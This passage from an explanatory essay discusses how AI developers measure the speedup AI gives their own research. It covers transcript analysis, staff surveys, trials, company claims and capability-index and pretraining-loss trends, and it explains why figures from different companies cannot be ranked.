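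Transcripts also include work that people would not have done without AI, which moves the time-saved estimate closer to a measure of uplift on new tasks. METR had one staff member look back at eight pull requests. This person would not have done about three and a half of them without AI, and those made up 47 percent of the estimated unaided time. If someone has a speed factor of 5 and the same share of extra work, each hour with AI produces work that would have taken 5 hours unaided. They would have done 2.65 hours of that work anyway, and the rest is extra work of uncertain value.

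The judge's errors mostly raise the estimate too. It assumed a generic experienced engineer would do the work, but staff tend to specialise and are faster at their usual tasks. It also read each transcript separately, so it could miss that a user had later undone the work or was retrying something that had failed in an earlier session. When METR asked several staff members at the end of a day how much faster Claude Code had made them, all gave figures lower than the transcript-based estimate.

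Much of the work of checking AI output does not appear in a transcript. If a METR employee read code for half an hour without typing a message, METR's method would count little or none of that time. Suppose a task would take five hours by hand and takes one hour in the session, plus an hour of testing afterwards. An estimate from the transcript would give a speed factor of 5, but the true figure is 2.5.

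Checking AI output can take a lot of time. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 18 percent of survey respondents mentioned the time needed to verify output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. Colleagues who have to deal with AI-generated material also lose time, which the user's transcripts don't show.

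Failures reduce the gain further. If an hour with AI fails to complete the same five-hour task a third of the time, and the user then does it by hand, the average time is 1 + 5/3, or 2.67 hours, and the speed factor falls from 5 to about 1.9. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (January 2026), Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take people longer, which are also the tasks where it could save the most time. According to iAfrica, Anthropic lowered its projection for the US economy from 1.8 percent a year to between 1 and 1.2 percent after allowing for such problems.

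METR calls its bound soft because some errors could make the estimated speedup too low. A person might gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, although METR doubts that this was true of its staff. Its method also counts ten minutes for a message that took seconds to write, which overstates the time spent with AI.

### What transcripts can do that trials cannot

Transcripts accumulate as people work, so studying them doesn't require anyone to give up AI or submit tasks to an experimenter. They also cover real, messy tasks, including the 20-hour jobs that developers kept out of METR's late-2025 trial. An AI company could analyse its research and product teams separately.

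The method also works when people run several agents at once, a practice that made developers' time records unreliable in that trial. METR counts an hour spent supervising several agents only once but includes the work of all of them. People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher speed factors, so METR suspects that its trials, in which developers did one task at a time, understated what AI can do. But running several agents may not have caused the higher speed factors, and the extra tasks may be less valuable.

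Researchers can repeat the analysis whenever a new model comes out. Anthropic (2026) did so in its March report, applying measures first used on conversations from November 2025 to conversations from February. Errors of scale matter less in such comparisons. If the judge's estimates are always twice the true time, they will still correctly show whether the speed factor has risen by half.

In Epoch AI's study of 41 core contributors to Codex, for example, the share of working days with output worth at least 24 hours of unaided work rose from 1 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 8.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. No one can do that much by hand in a day, so the trend suggests a growing speedup in software work, though the exact percentages depend on the judge. However, Epoch AI did not measure how long the contributors worked, and they may have taken on different kinds of work as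 the tools improved.

Researchers have to use the same judge to compare old and new transcripts. If they switch to a newer model, they need to run it on the old transcripts too. Otherwise, a change in the judge's estimates of how long tasks take without AI could look like a change in the time AI saves.

### Calibrating the estimates against timed work

METR suggests testing the method in a randomized trial. The judge would estimate how long tasks done with AI would have taken without it, and researchers would compare the average estimate with the average recorded time for tasks done without AI. A large difference would show that the judge's estimates are systematically too high or too low.

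Suppose tasks in the trial take 1.5 hours on average with AI and 2 hours without it, while the judge estimates that the AI-assisted tasks would have taken 3 hours by hand. The speed factor is 2 according to the transcripts and 1.33 according to the trial. The judge's estimates are 1.5 times too high, and researchers could divide later estimates for similar tasks by 1.5.

A single correction may not be enough, because Claude overestimated how long short tasks took and underestimated long ones. Researchers would need timed tasks of many lengths, including some that take days. If the judge's errors are typically a factor of 2.5 in either direction and independent of each other, 100 timed tasks would be enough to estimate its average error to within about 20 percent. Correcting an error that all the tasks share, such as overestimating how long one company's engineers would take, would require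 timed work from that company.

The estimate of how long a task takes with AI needs to be checked separately. Screen recordings could show how long users spend reading and testing between messages, and researchers could follow a sample of tasks until colleagues have reviewed the result and fixed any problems.

Time estimates will be hardest to calibrate for the tasks that AI speeds up most, because those are the tasks people least want to do by hand. A company could pay other engineers to redo a random sample of finished tasks without AI, after giving them time to learn the project. This would be expensive, but the sample could be a small fraction of the tasks in the transcripts. Even perfect time estimates wouldn't show how much the work was worth, so researchers would also have to ask which tasks people would have done without AI and record how they spent the rest of their week.

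## Why figures from different developers cannot be ranked

AI companies choose which of these methods to use and which results to publish. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn and 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Inshorts' *75% of Google's new code is AI-generated* also quotes him as saying that agents and engineers had completed a complex code migration six times as fast as engineers alone could have a year earlier.

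OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AI writes 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents in the company's research organisation run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The table lists these claims alongside figures from Anthropic and Microsoft and from Google's own trial.

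| Developer | Figure | Method | Unit | Population | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 4× | Staff survey, March 2026 | Output on projects people would have done anyway | 130 research staff | Imagined work without AI |
| Anthropic | About 8× | Telemetry, spring 2026 | Lines of merged code per person per day | Everyone who merged code in the past year | 2024 |
| OpenAI | 3.1 | Telemetry, August 2026 | Agent workdays per human workday | Research organisation | None |
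| OpenAI | 80% | President's statement, 2026 | Share of code that AI writes | Whole company | None |
| Google | 75% | Chief executive's statement, April 2026 | Share of new code that AI generates | Whole company | None |
| Google | 6× | Chief executive's example, April 2026 | Speed of one code migration | One project | Engineers alone, a year earlier |
| Google | 1.27× | Randomized trial, 2024 | Speed on one set task | 96 engineers | Engineers without the AI features |
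| Microsoft | +24% | Telemetry, early 2026 | Merged pull requests | Engineers who adopted command-line agents | Estimate of what they would have merged otherwise |

Three of the eight rows have no comparison with work done without AI, so they can't be speedups. The shares of AI-written code look the most alike, at 75 percent for Google, 80 for OpenAI and just over 80 for Anthropic. But Anthropic's share rises to 90 percent or more when it includes scripts and experimental code, a larger change than the gap between Google and OpenAI. Brockman has also said that in December 2025, models went from handling about 20 percent of typical engineering tasks to about 80 percent, which is a different measure from OpenAI's 80 percent share of code.

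OpenAI's figure of 3.1 is even easier to misread. OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, but Fortune (2026) reported the result as more than three days of "research output" for every day that human researchers work. An agent running around the clock accumulates three eight-hour workdays a day, even if it produces nothing useful. Use also varies widely among researchers, so the total is a poor guide to the typical one. The median researcher uses a little over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while someone at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

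### Four correct figures for the same gain

Even figures with a baseline can differ widely when the underlying gain is the same. Suppose four identical firms match METR's more extreme example, in which AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one and a document still takes an hour. Under the same square-root rule, staff get the most value by spending four hours a day on each, so their daily output of pull requests rises from 0.8 to four, while their output of documents stays at four.

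| What the firm does | Calculation | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a timed trial on the old day's tasks | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67× |
| Surveys staff about the value of their work | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24× |
| Surveys staff about speed on their current tasks | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3× |
| Counts pull requests | 4 / 0.8 | 5× |

In the trial, the old day's work of four documents and 0.8 pull requests takes 8 hours without AI and 4.8 hours with it. The highest figure is three times the lowest, even though nobody has made a mistake. Ranking the four firms by these figures would place them from first to last, although they are identical.

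The firms could also report their results differently. The firm that ran the trial could report a 40 percent cut in time, which sounds small next to a 400 percent rise in pull requests. The firm that counts pull requests could also count documents. Its staff used to finish a combined 4.8 pull requests and documents a day and now finish 8, so its figure would fall from 5× to 1.67×.

Real software data show a similar gap between units. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang on the stages of software production. The research found that AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on releases, the finished versions that developers publish. A company that counts lines would therefore report a much larger gain than one that counts releases, even if their engineers had made the same progress.

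### How a ranking can reverse

Now suppose AI really does help one firm more than another. At the leading firm, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, as before. At the trailing firm, it cuts the time only to two and a half hours, so staff there now produce four documents and 1.6 pull requests a day.

| Method | Leading firm | Trailing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Timed trial on old tasks | 1.67× | 1.33× |
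| Survey about value | 2.24× | 1.41× |
| Survey about speed on current tasks | 3× | 1.5× |
| Count of pull requests | 5× | 2× |

If both firms use the same method, the leading firm always reports the higher figure. But if the trailing firm counts pull requests and the leading firm runs a trial, the trailing firm reports 2× and the leading firm 1.67×, which reverses their order even though both figures are accurate.

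Realistic errors make this more likely. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If staff at the trailing firm do the same in a speed survey, their answer rises from 1.5× to 2.25×. In METR's late-2025 trial, some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If staff at the leading firm withhold half of their pull requests, the remaining tasks take 6 hours without AI and 4.4 with it, so the measured speed factor is only 1.36.

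The trailing firm then publishes 2.25× and the leading firm 1.36×. The true gains in value are 1.41× and 2.24× respectively, so the published figures are nearly reversed, and a reader could not tell this from the two numbers alone.

### Why repeating one method helps

Many errors matter less when a company compares its own figures over time. Suppose the published figure is the true one multiplied by some bias:

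published figure = bias × true figure.

If a company's staff always overstate their speedup from AI by a factor of 1.5, and the true speedup rises from 1.2 to 1.8, the company publishes 1.8 and then 2.7. Both published figures are too high, but their 50% increase matches the true increase because the bias cancels when the second figure is divided by the first.

Staff's overstatement of the gain cancels out when a company compares its own surveys only if the overstatement stays the same. If staff become more realistic and overstate the gain by a factor of 1.2 in the later survey, the company publishes 1.8 and then 2.16, which shows less than half of the actual growth. Chan and colleagues warn that answers can drift like this as people get used to their tools.

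Trials have a similar problem when better AI makes people less willing to work without it. If the leading firm had started with the trailing firm's AI and run a trial in which staff submitted all their tasks, it would have found a speed factor of 1.33. After the AI improved, staff withheld half of their pull requests from the next trial, which found 1.36. The measured speed factor barely changed, although the gain in value rose from 1.41× to 2.24×. METR's late-2025 trial was open to the same distortion.

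A stable bias can also mislead a company about whether it has reached a fixed threshold. If the true figure is 1.5 and staff overstate it by half, the survey gives 2.25, which is above a threshold of 2. Asking the same staff the same question every month would produce a consistent trend but would not correct this error.

Between companies, the bias has no reason to be equal. Dividing one company's figure by another's gives

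ratio of published figures = ratio of biases × ratio of true figures.

If each company's reported figure could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.5 times the true value, two companies with the same true speedup could report figures that differ by a factor of almost 1.9. Using the same questionnaire everywhere would remove differences in wording, but employees might still answer differently. Some work for a company that sells the tool, and some may have read more than others about how badly people judge their own speed, which may be why METR's staff gave low answers in its survey.

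### Flattering and reassuring figures

A company that can choose its method after seeing the results can pick the figure that suits its audience. The firms in the example could show customers and investors the 5× and show a regulator the 1.67×, and neither number would be false. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and that companies with weak results on AI research tests might omit them or publish them selectively.

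In Anthropic's February 2026 survey, the median respondent reported doubled output, but the company concluded that none of the respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic published both results. A company that published only the second result would make its model seem much less important to its research than one that published only the first.

METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because the company's staff survey was weak evidence. A loose method is a greater problem when a company uses it to argue that the risk is low. If staff underestimate how much AI speeds up their work, the company may postpone precautions it needs. Overestimates may lead it to take precautions too early, which also has drawbacks but is safer.

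Developers can also have an incentive to report rapid progress. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Regulators may read that as a warning, but it may also persuade investors that the company's models are ahead. The statement may well be accurate, but neither group can check it without knowing how the company measured its progress.

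The companies' safety rules don't provide a common scale either. Chan and colleagues compare the versions in force when they wrote. Anthropic's threshold was two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold was a model that would help every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress and OpenAI's concerns help for individual researchers, so a company could cross one without being near the other. Google DeepMind's rules recommend high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

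### The case for using several methods at one company

Chan and colleagues accept that all of these measures are flawed, but argue that companies should collect many of them because they have different weaknesses and can compensate for one another. Their paper, which comes mainly from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, its effect on progress and how well people can oversee it. Three of the 14 correspond closely to the methods behind the published speedup figures.

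One measure is a regular staff survey, which they consider highly feasible. Asking separately about coding, experiments, data analysis and other kinds of work would show where the gains are, and comparing teams would show whether AI helps safety research as much as capabilities research. They warn that the answers are subjective, that staff may tire of surveys, and that a list of old tasks would miss work that AI creates, such as reading its logs.

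Another metric comes from trials that compare people working with AI, people working without it and AI working alone. Most of the trials behind published figures lack the AI-only group. Including that group can show whether people still add anything on a given task, but researchers can explain why they do only if the trial specifies who does what. Chan and colleagues rate such trials as moderately feasible because skilled participants are expensive. They also point out that set tasks leave out much of the ambiguity of real research, that results depend on the participants' expertise and the tasks chosen, and that human performance is hard to reproduce, which makes trials hard to compare over time.

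One proposal for time tracking is to publish both the mean and the median share of working time that researchers spend on each activity. A shift from writing code and analysing results towards prompting AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation. But time spent does not reliably show the quality of the work, and a shorter review may take more mental effort. Data from people who have different levels of skill or work on different kinds of problems can also be difficult to combine.

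A company that uses these metrics together can find errors that it would miss with any one of them. Suppose staff report in a survey that they code three times as fast, but time tracking shows that they now spend twice as many hours reviewing code. The company would know that the survey answer leaves out an important drawback. A trial on a sample of the same work could then measure the combined effect of faster coding and longer review.

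Readers can sometimes rank developers if each one publishes several figures. Under METR's assumptions, uplift in value lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. If both firms in the example published these two figures accurately, readers would know that the leading firm's gain in value is between 1.67× and 3× and the trailing firm's is between 1.33× and 1.5×. The ranges don't overlap, so the leading firm's gain must be larger. But if staff at the trailing firm overstate their speed by half, the top of its range rises to 2.25×, and the order becomes uncertain again.

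Publishing several measures is better than publishing a single number, but adding methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. A staff survey and a language model's reading of transcripts both depend on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. If both estimates are too high, their agreement will look like confirmation. A count of merged code doesn't need such an estimate, but it rises whenever people take on extra tasks, just as the results of a speed survey do.

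OpenAI's September post is an example of using a broader set of measures. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. Researchers posted fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. Agents became more successful at researchers' tasks, as measured by an AI classifier, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

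OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) uses a wider range of measures, including how researchers spend their time, what they think of AI, how many lines of code they change and how the company's models score on a capability index. These measures support one another, but each is weaker evidence for a particular speedup. OpenAI concludes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research but expects overall progress to rise less than the individual metrics.

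Chan and colleagues doubt that such data can be compared across companies, which could define kinds of work differently or use different rules for crediting code to AI. They think productivity surveys are especially vulnerable to this problem. They suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data with a standard procedure, which would also make the results easier to trust. OpenAI also hopes the field will move towards shared measurement standards.

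Even perfectly standardised data on automation might not show how fast AI is advancing. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated most of its research but still depends on people for one essential activity, such as choosing a research direction. Its automation metrics would be high, but its progress would hardly have sped up. Automating that last activity could then accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

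### Measuring progress directly

One response is to measure the models instead of the people who build them. If AI makes research much faster, models should improve more quickly. A capability index combines results from many tests into one score, so models can be compared even if they were given different tests. Anthropic uses its own version of an index developed by Epoch AI. The slope of the index is the number of points gained per year, and dividing a recent slope by an earlier one gives the acceleration.

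For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on choices in the analysis. The range is wide partly because one unusually strong model can change the slope a lot. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that the earlier trend was about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, equivalent to about five months of extra progress.

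If the faster trend began on the old line six months before Mythos Preview, models gained 12.6 points in that time, compared with 6.8 at the old pace, so the slope is 1.9 times the earlier one. If it began only two months before, they gained 8.1 points instead of 2.3, a ratio of about 3.6. The estimated acceleration from the same model is therefore moderate or very large, depending on when the analyst assumes the faster trend began. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the old line, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score doesn't show that the frontier had slowed again.

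By October, there were more models to examine, including some that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of about a doubling covers well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

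The result depends on which models the analyst includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate rises from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9 with the additional internal models. With models from all developers, METR's estimate falls to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. If companies differ in how closely they tune their models to tests, their scores aren't a fair basis for ranking them either.

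The shape of the trend can also be interpreted in different ways. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and trend lines. A one-time jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data well. A one-time jump could come from training a larger model, while a lasting increase in the slope is closer to what we would expect if AI kept speeding up the research.

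None of these slopes shows why progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have developed such models without much help from AI, and progress would still have accelerated.

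METR could go further because it saw internal data. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't repeat the analysis or apply it to another company. METR says Anthropic wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is reasonable.

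The index can still serve as a rough check on surveys, because Greenblatt's formula can be reversed to convert a progress multiplier into a serial labor acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, as METR tentatively estimates, AI's contribution alone gives a multiplier of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. The corresponding labor acceleration is about 3.8, close to the fourfold output that Anthropic's staff reported in March. This agreement is weak evidence because the uncertainty is large. METR's estimates of the acceleration in progress range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, which gives labor accelerations from 1.2 to 8.7. That range also includes Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55, made in the spring. The calculation also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same amount of progress and that Greenblatt's formula is right.

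### What pretraining loss adds

Pretraining loss avoids some problems with tests, which become useless once models get nearly everything right. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first and largest stage of training. For each small piece of text, or token, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next, and the loss is

loss = −average of log(probability).

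In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. A lower loss means better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

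If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, these slopes mean that perplexity used to fall by about 2 percent a year and now falls by about 14 percent. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Nobody has shown that equal reductions in loss take the same amount of research or make a model more useful by the same amount, so these figures don't establish that OpenAI's research is seven times as fast.

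OpenAI's 7.1 and Anthropic's 1.9 also don't show that OpenAI has sped up more, because the first is a ratio of changes in loss and the second is a ratio of changes in test scores. Loss can also miss important progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A company that improved mainly in this stage would show little change in loss.

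Anthropic has also shared loss measurements, but they would be comparable with OpenAI's only if both companies tested their models on the same text and adjusted for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. Some text is easier to predict than other text, and OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's code.

The cause of the faster decline is also uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a possible explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had but had lacked a successful method for using. The loss would fall quickly for a while and then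 more slowly. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another proves better.

More data could help decide between these explanations. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate long after any backlog has run out, gw's account becomes less plausible. OpenAI could also publish how much computing power each model used, which would show how much of the improvement came from better methods. Chan and colleagues propose a related metric, the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given score. If the computing power needed halves in a year, efficiency has doubled. But they warn that the cause of an improvement can't be identified from this metric either, and that reaching an old score with less computing power doesn't mean the best score has risen.

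### What a figure must include

Before anyone can compare two companies' figures, each company has to publish the following details:

- **Quantity and unit.** The company should specify whether it measured speed on old tasks, speed on new tasks, value, a count of output or the pace of AI progress. It should also state whether "50 percent" means less time or more output.
- **Work covered.** A gain in coding needs to come with the share of research time that went to coding before AI. The company should separate research from product work and list any tasks that people do only because AI has made them faster.
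- **People and tasks left out.** Readers need the number of people the company invited, the number who took part and how it chose them. For a trial, they also need to know which tasks participants withheld or failed to finish.
- **Baseline.** "Without AI" can mean no AI at all, last year's model or the tools of 2024. If the baseline is an earlier period, the company should describe how its staff, computing power and priorities have changed since then.
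- **AI system and dates.** A figure for a model that only staff can use may not apply to the public version, and a survey in a model's first week captures first impressions.
- **Time and quality.** The company should explain how it counted waiting, work with several agents at once, review by colleagues and later repairs, and how it checked that the work was equally good with and without AI.
- **Calculation.** This includes the exact survey question or counting rule, the type of average, the range of uncertainty and any answers or data the company removed.
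- **Unpublished results.** The company should list the other measures it collected and state whether it chose the headline figure before seeing the results. An outside organisation could confirm this without revealing confidential data.

Google's 2024 trial comes closest to meeting these requirements. Its researchers published the task instructions, their statistical model and the interval around the result, so another company could set its own engineers the same task. The comparison would still cover only one small C++ programming task, and both companies would have to recruit engineers with similar experience and apply the same standard to the finished code.
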